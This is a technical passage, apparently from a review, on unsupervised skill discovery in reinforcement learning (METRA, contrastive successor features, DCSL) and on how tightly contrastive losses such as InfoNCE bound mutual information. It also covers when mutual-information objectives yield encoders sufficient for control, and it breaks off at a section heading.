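Seohong Park, Oleh Rybkin and Sergey Levine concluded that mutual information was the wrong target, and built METRA (Metric-Aware Abstraction) around a different one. Mutual information compares the joint distribution of states and codes with the one they would have if independent, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on how distinguishable the two are. METRA compares the same two distributions using the Wasserstein distance:

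$$I_{\mathcal{W}}(S;Z) = W\big(p(s,z),\; p(s)\,p(z)\big)$$

*Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) explains that the Wasserstein measure also grows with the distance between states. Suppose one skill walks left along a corridor and another walks right. Once an observer can tell them apart, the mutual information between skill and state is $\log 2$ whether they end up two centimetres or two kilometres apart, while the Wasserstein measure keeps increasing as they separate.

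METRA measures distance in steps. It trains an encoder so that each change in the representation points in the direction of the code, while no single step changes the representation by more than 1:

$$\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^\top z\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert \phi(s')-\phi(s)\rVert \le 1$$

The agent's reward for a step is the same inner product. Without discounting, the rewards over an episode add up to $(\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0))^\top z$, because the intermediate states cancel. The agent gets no reward for holding a pose, and can get a large total only by reaching a state many steps from where it started.

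The same formula gives zero total reward to any movement that returns to its starting state, however skilful the movement is. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* reports this problem from an attempt to combine METRA with repetitive reference motions, and bases its main method on DIAYN instead.

### A contrastive account of METRA

*Can a MISL Fly?* disputes METRA's explanation of why it works. The theory requires a constraint that limits the length of every step, but the algorithm uses a single penalty weight for all steps, so it limits only their average squared length. The best possible encoder would make that average 1. In a test with a four-legged ant, the average was 0.988, and the squared lengths of individual steps varied widely around it. METRA therefore does not solve the problem that would make its objective a Wasserstein distance.

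The next step compares METRA's objective with a lower bound on the mutual information between transitions and codes:

$$I(S,S';Z) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^\top z\big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{z'}\big[e^{(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^\top z'}\big]\Big]$$

This is InfoNCE except that the second term omits the positive. The first term is identical to METRA's. The second compares the transition with random codes, and for short steps it is close to $\lVert \phi(s')-\phi(s)\rVert^2/2d$, where $d$ is the dimension of the code. METRA also penalises the squared length of the step, so the two objectives have nearly the same form.

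The approximation is close at the relevant scale. With $d = 2$ and a step of length 1, it gives 0.25, and the exact value is 0.236. The measured slope in the ant experiment was 0.231. However, this match holds for one fixed penalty weight, and METRA adjusts its weight during training.

The two approaches differ more in the reward. Mutual-information methods normally reward the agent with the whole bound, while METRA uses only the first term. The omitted term lowers the reward, especially for long steps. With $d = 2$, a step of length 1 in the right direction earns 1 under METRA's reward and 0.76 under the full bound, while a step of length 4 earns 4 and 1.58. *Can a MISL Fly?* calls the omitted term "anti-exploration" and interprets its removal as a form of information bottleneck, an objective that trades information about the code against information kept about the transition. That interpretation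 depends on several approximations, and the experiments are better evidence for removing the term.

Contrastive successor features (CSF) is a simpler method based on these insights. It trains the encoder with the contrastive bound and rewards the agent with the bound's first term alone. This reward is an inner product with $z$, so CSF can learn successor features instead of a separate scalar value. A network $\psi(s,a,z)$ predicts these features, which are the discounted sum of future changes in the representation, and the action value is $\psi(s,a,z)^\top z$. To reach a goal $g$, the agent uses the direction from $\phi(s)$ to $\phi(g)$ as its code.

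Tests on the ant show which parts matter:

- Replacing METRA's encoder objective with the contrastive bound fully preserved its performance.
- Putting the omitted term back into CSF's reward stopped it from discovering skills.
- Three other score functions in place of the inner product failed catastrophically, including a general network that takes both states together.

CSF also multiplies the second term of the encoder's loss by a coefficient $\xi$, set to 5. Any value above 1 makes the expression a looser lower bound on mutual information, yet the ant covered more ground with values of 2, 5 and 10 than with 1 or less. This is direct evidence that tightening the bound is not what makes these methods explore, though it comes from one environment with five runs per setting.

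CSF and METRA performed about equally well across six robot tasks, with ten runs per task. CSF explored much more than METRA in one object-manipulation task but less with a four-legged robot. It was better at reaching goals with the ant but somewhat worse with the four-legged robot, the humanoid and a kitchen task. Both methods generally beat CIC and DIAYN. This doesn't necessarily contradict CIC's strong results on URLB, because URLB lets the agent retrain its policy for each task, while these tests measure coverage, goal-reaching and control through fixed skills.

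METRA correctly argues that rewarding mutual information alone does not make an agent explore, and CSF's failure with the full bound confirms this. But fixing the problem does not require a Wasserstein distance, since a contrastive encoder and a reward without the bound's second term do equally well. Later papers, including *COLLIE* (2026) and *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026), still tend to treat the two approaches as separate families.

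For a new project, CSF is easier to set up than METRA because it replaces three of METRA's settings with one. The length of the code still needs careful tuning. It ranged from two numbers for the ant to nine for an object-manipulation task, and CSF was more sensitive to its length than METRA was. Neither method has a proven record in environments with many objects or much randomness.

Both also learn skills before anyone specifies a task, which can waste effort on useless behaviours. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) describes an alternative, Wayfarer, in which the agent's choices on the task influence which skills it learns, and those skills give it more choices.

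### When the encoder recovers the true state

*Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why the inner product matters. It proves that under certain conditions CSF's encoder recovers the environment's state variables up to a linear map, so that $\phi(o) = \mathbf{A}s$, where $o$ is what the agent observes, such as an image, and $s$ is the true state behind it, such as positions and speeds. When $\mathbf{A}$ is invertible, the encoder never gives two different states the same representation.

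The proof makes several assumptions. The skill codes have length 1 and vary enough that their differences span the state space. Each step changes the state by the same amount. For a given code, the changes follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on a sphere, centered on the code's direction. Across all codes, every direction of change is equally common. An ideal observer could identify the skill from a single change, and different states never produce the same observation. Finally, the score is an inner product, and training finds the best possible encoder.

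A simplified case shows why the inner product and the variety of codes matter. Write $\Delta s$ for the true change in state and $\Delta\phi$ for the change in the representation. The true probability of a code is then proportional to $e^{\kappa z^\top \Delta s}$, where $\kappa$ now measures how tightly the changes cluster. The network's probability is proportional to $e^{z^\top \Delta\phi}$. If training makes the two probabilities equal for every code, then any two codes satisfy

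$$(z_i - z_j)^\top(\Delta\phi - \kappa\,\Delta s) = 0$$

When the differences between codes span every direction, the only solution is $\Delta\phi = \kappa\,\Delta s$, so the change in the representation is proportional to the change in the true state. With too few codes, the encoder could distort the directions they don't span without affecting the loss. If a general network replaced the inner product, almost any representation could produce the same probabilities.

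The assumptions are hard for a real robot to satisfy. An ant's position and speed cannot change independently, so not every direction of change is equally likely. Two of the assumptions also conflict if taken literally, because a von Mises–Fisher distribution gives every direction some probability, so no single change can identify the skill with certainty. Reizinger and colleagues support the distributional assumptions with measurements from *Can a MISL Fly?*, but those measurements describe METRA's learned representation of one ant, not the true changes in its state.

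The experiments are still encouraging. Reizinger and colleagues fitted a linear map between the encoder's output and the simulator's true state. The fit was strong for three robots when the encoder received the state directly, but this is a fairly easy test because the encoder could succeed by copying its input. More convincingly, the fit for the state remained high when the encoder received camera images of the ant, a four-legged robot, although the fit for changes between states was only moderate. Training with a small fixed set of codes reduced both the fit and the area the ant explored, as the theory predicts.

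Encoders with too few dimensions to hold the ant's full state still transferred well to new tasks, and some did better than larger ones, so good control did not require recovering the whole state. A poor linear fit is therefore no reason to reject an encoder that performs well, though a good fit is still useful evidence that the encoder has kept information.

The paper also proves that a policy with maximum entropy, which chooses all actions with equal probability, cannot produce distinct skills. This is a reason to avoid a very strong bonus for randomness, but it does not rule out a moderate one. CSF uses an automatically adjusted bonus.

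### Skills from recorded behaviour

The methods so far generate their own data, but a designer may already have recordings of useful behaviour. Choi and Seo (2025), in *Dynamic Contrastive Skill Learning with State-Transition Based Skill Clustering*, extract skills from such recordings without task labels. Earlier methods usually encode a skill as a fixed-length sequence of actions, so grasping a cup on the left and one on the right look like different skills because the arm movements differ. Choi and Seo's method, DCSL, instead encodes how the state changes.

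DCSL first cuts the recordings into segments of ten steps. It takes the first state, the last state and two states in between, and a recurrent network compresses these four into a skill vector $z$. The anchor is the first state together with $z$, the positive is the later of the two intermediate states, and the negatives are states from segments with other skills. The score is an inner product, and the loss classifies each pair separately as matching or not, as in the main version of Eysenbach and colleagues' goal-reaching method. (Choi and Seo equate the minimum of this loss with the negative of the mutual information. That cannot be right, because the loss is never below zero.)

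DCSL then uses the score to set the length of each skill. Starting from the first state, it extends the segment while the score of the following states stays above a threshold, within fixed limits on length. It repeats this at intervals during training, so a short movement such as picking up an object can become a skill of its own. For a new task, a second policy learns which skill to use, and a separate network predicts the state where each skill should end.

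The fairest comparison is with SkiMo, which uses skills of ten actions, when both methods train that second policy with SAC. The table shows the average number of steps to finish each task, so lower is better.

| Task | SkiMo | DCSL |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 834 | 454 |
| Ant, large maze | 882 | 672 |
| Kitchen | 251 | 165 |
| Moving an object, cleanest recordings | 58 | 80 |
| Moving an object, mixed recordings | 87 | 56 |
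| Moving an object, noisiest recordings | 200 | 64 |

DCSL had its largest advantage on the noisiest recordings and was slower on the cleanest. Removing either the contrastive score or the adjustment of skill lengths also hurt performance most on noisy data. This suggests that the method mainly helps to separate useful behaviour from irrelevant movement. Its success rate in the medium maze varied widely, averaging 68% with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points over five runs.

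Variable skill lengths are a disadvantage when the agent plans ahead instead of learning a second policy. With a planner, DCSL used all 1,000 steps in both mazes, whereas SkiMo with the same planner finished the medium maze in 311. Choi and Seo attribute this to the planner, which cannot look ahead reliably when skills can differ in length.

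## How much mutual information the loss certifies

Many of the methods described so far claim to maximise mutual information, and their training loss gives an estimate of it, $\log K - \mathcal{L}$. If the conditions of the bound hold, an estimate of 4 nats means that the anchor and its positive share at least 4 nats. They might share 50 nats, and the encoder might still be poor for control.

### Deriving the bound

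Call a pair "true" if its members occurred together and "random" if chance paired them. Let $r$ be the density ratio of a pair, so that the mutual information $I$ is the average of $\log r$ over true pairs. The proof by Poole and colleagues rests on the fact that $\log u \le u - 1$ for every positive $u$. For any positive function $g$ of a pair, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[\log g] - I = \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}\Big[\log \frac{g}{r}\Big] \le \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}\Big[\frac{g}{r}\Big] - 1 \le \mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}[g] - 1$$

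The last step works because $r$ is how much more often a pair occurs among true pairs than among random ones, so dividing by $r$ turns one kind of average into the other. (Pairs that never truly occur drop out, which is why the sign is not an equality.) Rearranged, the result is

$$I \ge 1 + \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[\log g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}[g]$$

This is the NWJ bound, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan. To get from here to InfoNCE, let $g$ also depend on $K-1$ negatives, which is allowed because they are independent of the pair, and choose

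$$g = \frac{e^{f(x,y_1)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f(x,y_j)}}$$

This is $K$ times the probability that the network assigns to $y_1$. In a random pair, $y_1$ is just one more negative. The $K$ probabilities add up to 1 and no candidate is special, so each averages $1/K$ and $g$ averages exactly 1. The two ones in the NWJ bound cancel, leaving

$$I \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[\log g] = \log K - \mathcal{L}$$

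Van den Oord and colleagues had derived the same inequality by replacing the sum over the negatives with its expected value, an approximation that is accurate only when there are many negatives. The argument above does not use this approximation, and it holds for any score function, even an untrained one.

The $\log K$ cap follows from the same formula. The numerator of $g$ is one of the $K$ terms in the sum in the denominator, so $g$ cannot exceed $K$ and the estimate cannot exceed $\log K$. The cap is 4.85 nats with 128 candidates and 6.24 nats with CURL's 512. Each doubling of $K$ adds only 0.69 nats.

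Certifying 20 nats would take at least $e^{20}$ candidates, or about 485 million. Observations in a simple environment can share that much information. For example, two successive observations might both reveal which of 1,000 cells the agent is in, which of eight directions it faces and whether each of 16 doors is open. If all combinations are equally likely and nothing changes between the two observations, they share $\log(1000 \times 8 \times 2^{16})$, or 20.1 nats.

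A loss near zero is therefore hard to interpret. With 128 candidates, a loss of 0.1 gives an estimate of 4.75 nats, but the true value could be 5 or 20. Two encoders cannot be ranked by their estimates when both are this close to the cap. A loss of 2.5 gives an estimate of 2.35 nats, which is too far below the cap for the cap alone to explain it. Either the two variables share little information or the loss is missing much of what they share.

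The estimate must also use pairs the network did not train on. A large network can memorise which items in a small dataset belong together, and its training loss would then approach zero even if the pairs were random. Poole and colleagues note that their analysis assumes unlimited data and does not cover this case.

### The quantity that InfoNCE measures exactly

InfoNCE usually underestimates the mutual information well before it reaches the cap. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues explain this in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* by examining what the loss measures.

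Suppose the positive is at a uniformly random position in a list of $K$ candidates. The initial uncertainty about its position is $\log K$. The lowest possible loss is the uncertainty that remains after an ideal observer sees the anchor and the whole list. The highest possible estimate is $\log K$ minus this loss, which is the information the anchor and list together provide about the positive's position.

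Ryu and colleagues identify this as a K-way Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how easily an observer can tell $K$ distributions apart. Here, each position that the positive could occupy gives one distribution over lists. InfoNCE is a tight bound on this divergence because a perfect score function attains it, but for finite $K$ InfoNCE is generally a loose bound on mutual information.

For example, suppose an agent is in one of four equally likely rooms, and the anchor and its positive both reveal the room and nothing else. They share $\log 4$, or 2 bits, of mutual information. With four candidates the cap is also 2 bits, but InfoNCE cannot certify the full amount, because each negative has a one-in-four chance of coming from the anchor's room, and when one does, even an ideal observer has to guess. The table shows how often this happens with three negatives.

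| Negatives from the anchor's room | Probability | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27/64 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 27/64 | 1 bit |
| 2 | 9/64 | 1.58 bits |
| 3 | 1/64 | 2 bits |

On average, 0.68 bits of uncertainty remain, so the best possible estimate is 1.32 bits.

Ryu and colleagues also offer a general formula for the most that InfoNCE can reach when the true divergence, here the mutual information, is $D$ nats:

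$$D - \log\Big(1 + \frac{e^{D} - 1}{K}\Big)$$

At 2 bits this gives 1.19 bits with four candidates and 1.93 with 64. These figures are useful as approximations, but they are not upper limits. The proof applies Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction (the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, and the proof needs the reverse). The four rooms are a counterexample:

| Candidates | Cap | Formula | Best possible estimate |
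|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 bits | 1.19 bits | 1.32 bits |
| 16 | 4 bits | 1.75 bits | 1.85 bits |
| 64 | 6 bits | 1.93 bits | 1.97 bits |

The error does not affect the main result, that InfoNCE estimates the K-way divergence and approaches the mutual information only as $K$ grows, but it does change the arithmetic slightly. With many rooms and exactly as many candidates as rooms, the best estimate falls 0.57 nats short of the true mutual information. Ten times as many candidates reduce the shortfall to about 0.05 nats. Certifying 20 nats therefore takes at least 485 million candidates.

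### Slack that more candidates cannot remove

The encoder is one source of slack in the bound. The score depends on the observations only through their representations, so the estimate is a lower bound on the information that the representations share, which is at most what the observations share and usually less. This slack is often desirable. For example, an encoder that drops a flickering television lowers the estimate without losing anything needed for control.

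The score function may also be too restricted to express the true density ratios. Whenever the network's probabilities differ from those of the ideal observer, the loss rises by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. Temperature gives a simple case. A cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so with BeCL's temperature of 0.5, the positive's score can exceed a negative's by at most 4. With 128 candidates, the loss can then never fall below

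$$\log(1 + 127\,e^{-4}) = 1.20 \text{ nats}$$

and the estimate can never exceed 3.65 nats, although the cap is 4.85. At a temperature of 0.1 this restriction practically disappears.

Two tests after training can distinguish some of these causes. If the estimate rises when the same frozen encoder and score function are evaluated with more candidates, the number of candidates was limiting it. If it rises when a more flexible score function is trained on the frozen representations, the original score function was limiting it. Neither test can detect information that the encoder discarded.

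A replay buffer can cause a different problem, because it can change what the loss measures. The proof assumes that negatives follow the same overall distribution as positives. If positives have distribution $p(y)$ and negatives come from another distribution $q(y)$, the same argument gives

$$\log K - \mathcal{L} \le I(X;Y) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y)\,\|\,q(y)\big)$$

The InfoNCE estimate can exceed the mutual information when the negatives come from a different distribution than the positives. Suppose an agent has recently moved to a new room. Its anchors and positives all come from that room, but half of the negatives are old observations from the previous one. The critic can reject these old observations without using the anchor. This alone can push the estimate towards 0.69 nats, even if anchors and positives are otherwise unrelated and the true mutual information is zero.

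Using the other anchors' positives as negatives, as is usual, avoids this mismatch because positives and negatives then come from the same part of the buffer. The estimate still applies to the mixture of old policies that filled the buffer, which may differ considerably from the agent's current behaviour.

The pairs in a batch must also be independent. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, proved that otherwise the estimate is in general neither a lower nor an upper bound on the mutual information. In their test, each pair consisted of two correlated numbers, and all pairs in a batch shared a random offset. The estimate exceeded the true mutual information.

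In such a batch, the loss bounds the information that the anchor and positive share once the offset is known, which can be larger or smaller than what they share overall. A batch drawn from a single episode or game level has the same structure because every pair shares the same layout and colours.

Negatives that break the independence rule can still improve an encoder. Tschannen and colleagues point out that in the CPC speech experiments, negatives from the same speaker worked better than negatives from a mixture of speakers. With same-speaker negatives, the network can't identify the positive by the voice and has to use the speech sounds. Negatives from the same episode can likewise prevent an agent's encoder from identifying the positive by features that stay constant within an episode. Designers can still use such negatives, but they should not treat $\log K - \mathcal{L}$ as a bound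 on the overall mutual information when they do.

### Why uncapped estimators do not solve the problem

A better general-purpose estimator cannot simply remove the cap. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) shows that any lower bound that holds with high confidence for every distribution needs a sample size that grows exponentially with the bound.

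A source that produces a new value every time has unlimited entropy. Another source, which picks at random from a list of a trillion values, has an entropy of only 27.6 nats, but a million draws from it will more often than not contain no repeats and so look just like draws from the first. A method that sees only a million draws therefore cannot safely certify more than 27.6 nats of entropy. The same limit applies to mutual information, because a variable's mutual information with an exact copy of itself is its entropy.

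This limit depends on the total number of samples, whereas the log-K cap depends on the number of candidates in each comparison. Even with a million batches of 128, the InfoNCE estimate cannot exceed log 128, or about 4.85 nats. Other estimators therefore have some room to improve on InfoNCE, but doing so brings other drawbacks.

The NWJ bound, for example, has no cap, and with the ideal score function its average equals the mutual information, but its estimates have high variance. If there are 22,026 equally likely rooms, two observations of the same room share 10 nats. When the bound is estimated from batches of 64 random pairs, 99.7% of batches contain no random pair from the same room, and the estimate is 11 nats. Most of the other batches contain exactly one such pair, and the estimate drops to about −333 nats. The average over all batches is the correct 10 nats, but a single batch is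 rarely informative.

Poole and colleagues designed a family of bounds that interpolates between NWJ and InfoNCE using a parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The cap becomes $\log(K/\alpha)$. With $K = 64$ candidates and $\alpha = 0.01$, the cap rises from 4.16 to 8.76 nats.

"On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information" tested the bounds on pairs of 20-dimensional Gaussian variables whose correlation, and therefore mutual information, increased in steps. InfoNCE gave steady estimates that levelled off at the log of the batch size, while NWJ followed the true value but was very noisy. On a harder version, in which one variable's components were mixed and then cubed, a bound that interpolates between the two did best, with $\alpha = 0.01$. No method achieved both low bias and low variance when the mutual information was large.

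The accuracy of the gradient matters more for training an encoder than the accuracy of the mutual-information estimate. Poole and colleagues also measured gradient accuracy, using a Gaussian model whose true gradient they could compute. Bounds close to InfoNCE gave the most accurate gradients when the batch and the mutual information were small, and bounds close to NWJ did better when both were large. InfoNCE's bias can therefore be worth accepting in small batches in exchange for a usable gradient.

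Training and measurement can also use different numbers of candidates. The ideal score function is the same for every $K$, so a network trained with 256 candidates can be frozen and evaluated with 100,000 held-out ones. This raises the cap from 5.5 to 11.5 nats.

### Does a tighter bound give a better encoder?

If contrastive encoders were poor because the bound is loose, tightening it should improve them. Tschannen and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. They used the top half of each image as the anchor and the bottom half as the positive, in batches of 128. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the digit from the representation of the top half. The same kind of classifier got about 85% right from raw pixels, while networks trained with labels reached about 94%.

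The most revealing experiment used invertible encoders, whose input can be recovered exactly from their output. Such encoders lose no information, so the mutual information between the two representations stays the same whatever their weights are. Both the InfoNCE estimate and the classifier's accuracy still rose during training, so the gain in accuracy cannot have come from an increase in mutual information.

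Tschannen and colleagues then trained an encoder of the same design to make classification as hard as possible. The classifier did worse on this encoder's output than on raw pixels, although the encoder also preserved all the information. A compressed image file likewise contains everything in the picture, but in a form that a linear classifier can hardly use.

They also tried a network that could discard information but initially passed its input through almost unchanged. Before training, they added the same random noise to both halves of each image. Because the halves shared this noise, discarding it would lower the mutual information between their encodings. Training nevertheless made the encoder steadily harder to invert while accuracy improved, which suggests the encoder was suppressing part of the noise. Minimizing the loss was evidently not moving the encoder towards maximum mutual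 information.

The score function mattered too. The simplest took an inner product through a learned matrix, another first passed each representation through its own small network, and the most flexible used a single network that received both representations together. The two simpler functions clearly did better than the flexible one, which barely beat raw pixels. Under the NWJ bound, the flexible function gave the tightest estimate, while the simplest gave the loosest and the most accurate classifier. With InfoNCE, all three estimates were close to the highest achievable value, so the evidence that a looser bound can be better comes mainly from NWJ.

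A likely explanation is that a flexible score function can match items however the encoder arranges the information, while a simple one can succeed only if the encoder puts matching items close together. This is the aim of metric learning, an older field that trains networks to place similar items near each other and dissimilar ones far apart. Tschannen and colleagues show that InfoNCE with a shared encoder and an inner-product score equals an existing metric-learning loss, up to a constant and a change of sign.

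Finally, they trained a convolutional encoder and a fully connected one to reach the same estimate, first 2 nats and then 4. The convolutional encoder gave clearly better representations in both cases, although the two did equally well when trained with labels. Encoders with the same estimate can therefore produce representations of quite different quality.

These experiments used small images and a linear classifier, and an agent's policy network can extract information that a linear classifier cannot. But the skill-learning experiments with CSF suggest the same conclusion, since a simple score function and a looser bound both helped.

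Ryu and colleagues built a better estimator and tested whether it also made a better encoder. Their method, InfoNCE-anchor, adds the answer "none of these" to the matching task and includes lists for which that answer is correct. (The "anchor" is this extra answer, not the item being matched.) The extra answer has a fixed score, so adding the same number to all the other scores now changes the probabilities. This removes the unknown term that InfoNCE leaves in its scores, so the network learns the density ratios themselves. Averaging their logarithms over true pairs gives an estimate with no log-K cap. However, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound, since a network that overestimates the ratios will overestimate the mutual information.

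InfoNCE-anchor works well as an estimator. Ryu and colleagues tested it on Gaussian data, digit images and text representations with known mutual information between 2 and 10 bits. With a batch size of 64, which limits InfoNCE estimates to 6 bits, InfoNCE-anchor tracked the true values more closely than any competing method. The learned ratios also helped predict which proteins interact, a task where ordinary InfoNCE scores aren't comparable across pairs.

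The encoders were no better, however. Ryu and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and fitted a linear classifier to its output:

| Training loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 65.98% |
| InfoNCE-anchor | 65.74% |
| InfoNCE-anchor with a single candidate | 61.69% |

The difference between the first two rows is too small to mean much without repeated runs. The version in the third row also learns true density ratios, but it scores one candidate at a time, and it did worse. Scoring many candidates together therefore seems to help for a reason other than accurate estimation, perhaps because a longer list is more likely to contain negatives that closely resemble the positive.

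More candidates are no guarantee of improvement either. Tschannen and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work in which additional negatives made representations worse.

InfoNCE-anchor might be worth trying for a goal-reaching agent, though. It removes the unknown term that can make such an agent rank its actions wrongly, and its extra answer would be an alternative to the penalty that Eysenbach and colleagues used. This is a conjecture, because Ryu and colleagues did not test it on agents.

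*When Softmax Fails at the Top* (Erol, Evren and colleagues, 2026) suggests that other changes to InfoNCE are more promising than improving the bound. The paper examines how the loss treats hard negatives, the ones most similar to the anchor. The softmax in InfoNCE corresponds to adding random noise with no upper limit to each score and picking the highest total. But cosine similarities cannot exceed 1, and those of the hardest negatives are close to 1. The proposed loss, WEINCE, measures how far each candidate's similarity falls below 1 and mixes this into the usual scores when the negatives come close to that maximum. It improved frozen representations on all five image benchmarks in the study without adding trainable parameters, and the argument for it doesn't depend on a tighter estimate of mutual information.

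This weakens the idea that encoders generalise poorly because the bound is loose. Yu and colleagues try to get around the cap by choosing negatives according to skill. Their method may still be good, but its gains need not come from the bound. The cap can matter when distinguishing the positive requires more candidates than the batch contains. Whether it does has to be shown for each task, ideally by varying only the number of candidates.

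### The case for the information view

Some work from 2025 defends the link between contrastive learning and mutual information. Many contrastive methods train a classifier to tell true pairs from random ones, which maximises a two-way Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of mutual information. *Connecting Jensen–Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (Dorent, Golland and Wells, 2025) derives the tightest general lower bound on mutual information that this divergence implies, so raising the divergence raises the guaranteed minimum of mutual information.

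This guarantee holds for losses that score each pair separately, like the main version of Eysenbach and colleagues' goal-reaching method. But a higher guaranteed minimum does not mean that the mutual information has increased. The two-way divergence also cannot exceed $\log 2$, so large amounts of information produce only tiny differences just below that limit, which are hard to measure.

*Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization* (Sabby, Sui and colleagues, 2025) uses mutual information to explain design choices that began as practical tricks. It starts from the Donsker–Varadhan bound, another lower bound on mutual information, which rises when true pairs score high and falls when random pairs do. An algorithm can raise this bound by updating both encoders together or by holding one fixed while it updates the other. The second option resembles using a momentum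 encoder, as CURL and ATC do.

The account's guarantee of steady improvement assumes that part of the objective is concave in the encoder's weights, which Sabby and colleagues acknowledge is not true of deep networks in general. The account also explains how an algorithm might increase the bound, but not whether a higher bound gives a better encoder.

Mutual information can also be easier to estimate for some kinds of data than the general limits suggest. The abstract of a conference talk, *Mutual Information Estimators for Optimal Joint Embeddings*, reports that representations of high-dimensional data are jointly Gaussian under a broad range of conditions, and that existing methods then capture the mutual information accurately. This doesn't contradict McAllester and Stratos, whose limit applies to methods that make no assumptions about the distribution. Anyone relying on the result would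 need to check that an agent's representations are close to Gaussian.

The most practical evidence comes from robot policies built on large vision-language models with frozen weights, which Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied in *The Layer Mystery of VLA*. A designer has to choose which of the model's layers should feed the network that outputs movements. The reliable way to choose is to train and test a policy for every layer, but this takes a lot of compute. Liu, Yang and colleagues instead trained a score function to match expert actions with each layer's representations, and chose the layer with the highest InfoNCE estimate.

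Across three models and two sets of simulated tasks, this choice gave an average success rate 3.7 percentage points below that of the best layer, compared with 17.9 points below for always using the deepest layer. It also took 9 to 33 times less computing. The estimate predicted success well in five of the six model and task-set combinations (rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.94) and weakly in the sixth (0.36). Always using layer 16 would have done slightly better on average, but picking that layer would have required all the test results.

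The paper reports that the bound was tight in these experiments, but it cannot have been tight at every layer. Each layer computes its output from the one before, so it cannot contain more information about the action than earlier layers do, and tight estimates would never rise with depth. The measured estimates did rise in places, following the success rates. If a later layer's estimate is half a nat higher than an earlier layer's, the earlier estimate must be at least half a nat too low.

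Liu, Yang and colleagues explain the match between estimates and success by arguing that both tasks favour representations with less irrelevant information. A simpler possibility is that the score function and the policy cannot easily extract information from the same layers. If so, the slack in the bound is partly why the estimate is useful, because information that a small network cannot extract is of little use to the small network that controls the robot.

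## Checking that the encoder keeps what control needs

Even if the bound were perfectly tight and training reached the highest possible mutual information, the encoder might not keep everything an agent needs. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found that this depends on which variables the mutual information is measured between. With some common choices, an encoder can reach the maximum and still merge states that call for opposite actions, so better estimates of mutual information cannot fix the problem.

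### When merging two states does no harm

Rakelly and colleagues define two levels of sufficiency. An encoder $\phi$ is $\pi^*$-sufficient if it never gives the same representation to states with different optimal policies:

$$\phi(s_1)=\phi(s_2)\;\Rightarrow\;\pi^*_r(\cdot\mid s_1)=\pi^*_r(\cdot\mid s_2)$$

It is $Q^*$-sufficient if merged states also have the same optimal value for every action:

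$$\phi(s_1)=\phi(s_2)\;\Rightarrow\;Q^*_r(s_1,a)=Q^*_r(s_2,a)\ \text{ for every } a$$

Each condition must hold for every reward function $r$ in a chosen set, which can cover one known task or all the tasks an agent might face.

In the earlier corridor example, when the charging dock is to the left, moving left is best from both three and ten steps away. An encoder that merges these two positions can therefore still be $\pi^*$-sufficient. It isn't $Q^*$-sufficient, because with $\gamma = 0.9$, moving left is worth 0.81 from the nearer position and 0.39 from the farther one.

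Li, Walsh and Littman proved in 2006 that Q-learning, a basic algorithm that updates its action values after each step, converges to the optimal policy if the representation meets the stricter condition, $Q^*$-sufficiency. If the representation is only $\pi^*$-sufficient, it can express the optimal policy, but Q-learning may never find it. Neither condition guarantees fast learning. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) extends the idea to encoders of goals and proves that preserving the action values is enough to preserve the optimal actions there too.

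Rakelly and colleagues call an objective sufficient only if every encoder that maximises it is sufficient. An insufficient objective can therefore still produce a sufficient encoder, but maximising it does not guarantee one.

### Three things to maximise

They compare three objectives, where $Z_t$ is the representation of the state at time $t$ and $A_t$ is the action:

| Objective | Formula | What it relates |
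|---|---|---|
| Forward information | $I(Z_{t+1};\,Z_t,A_t)$ | State and action with the next state |
| State-only information | $I(Z_{t+k};\,Z_t)$ | A state with a later state |
| Inverse information | $I(A_t;\,Z_{t+k}\mid Z_t)$ | The action with a later state, given the current one |

CPC, ST-DIM and ATC omit the actions, so they belong in the second row. DRIML is close to the first row. Training a network to predict which action led from one state to another is close to the third. CURL fits none of the rows because it matches two views of the same moment.

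Forward information is sufficient for every reward that depends only on the state. The proof, slightly shortened, starts from the fact that encoding cannot add information:

$$I(Z_{t+1};Z_t,A_t)\;\le\; I(S_{t+1};Z_t,A_t)\;\le\; I(S_{t+1};S_t,A_t)$$

An encoder that copies the whole state reaches the right-hand side, so any encoder that maximises forward information must reach it too. Both inequalities then become equalities. The second equality means that, given $Z_t$ and the action, $S_t$ provides no further information about the next state. Two states with the same representation must therefore have the same distribution over next states for every action. Future rewards depend on the states the agent reaches, so the two states also have the same action values.

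The proof assumes that the data include every state and action, that the encoder's input is a full Markov state, and that training finds the exact maximum. The restriction on rewards also matters, because an encoder can maximise forward information while discarding what the agent needs to earn reward. Suppose a lamp turns red or green at random at each step, and the agent earns a reward for pressing the button of the same colour. The lamp doesn't affect the next state, so the encoder can ignore it and still maximise forward information. If the reward is known, training the encoder to predict it from the state and action, as TACO does, makes the encoder keep this information.

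Like other objectives that choose pairs by time, forward information has the drawback that the encoder must keep everything predictable, even what is irrelevant to the task. Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that no smaller representation would work for all tasks, but they do not prove it.

### How state-only information can lose a turn

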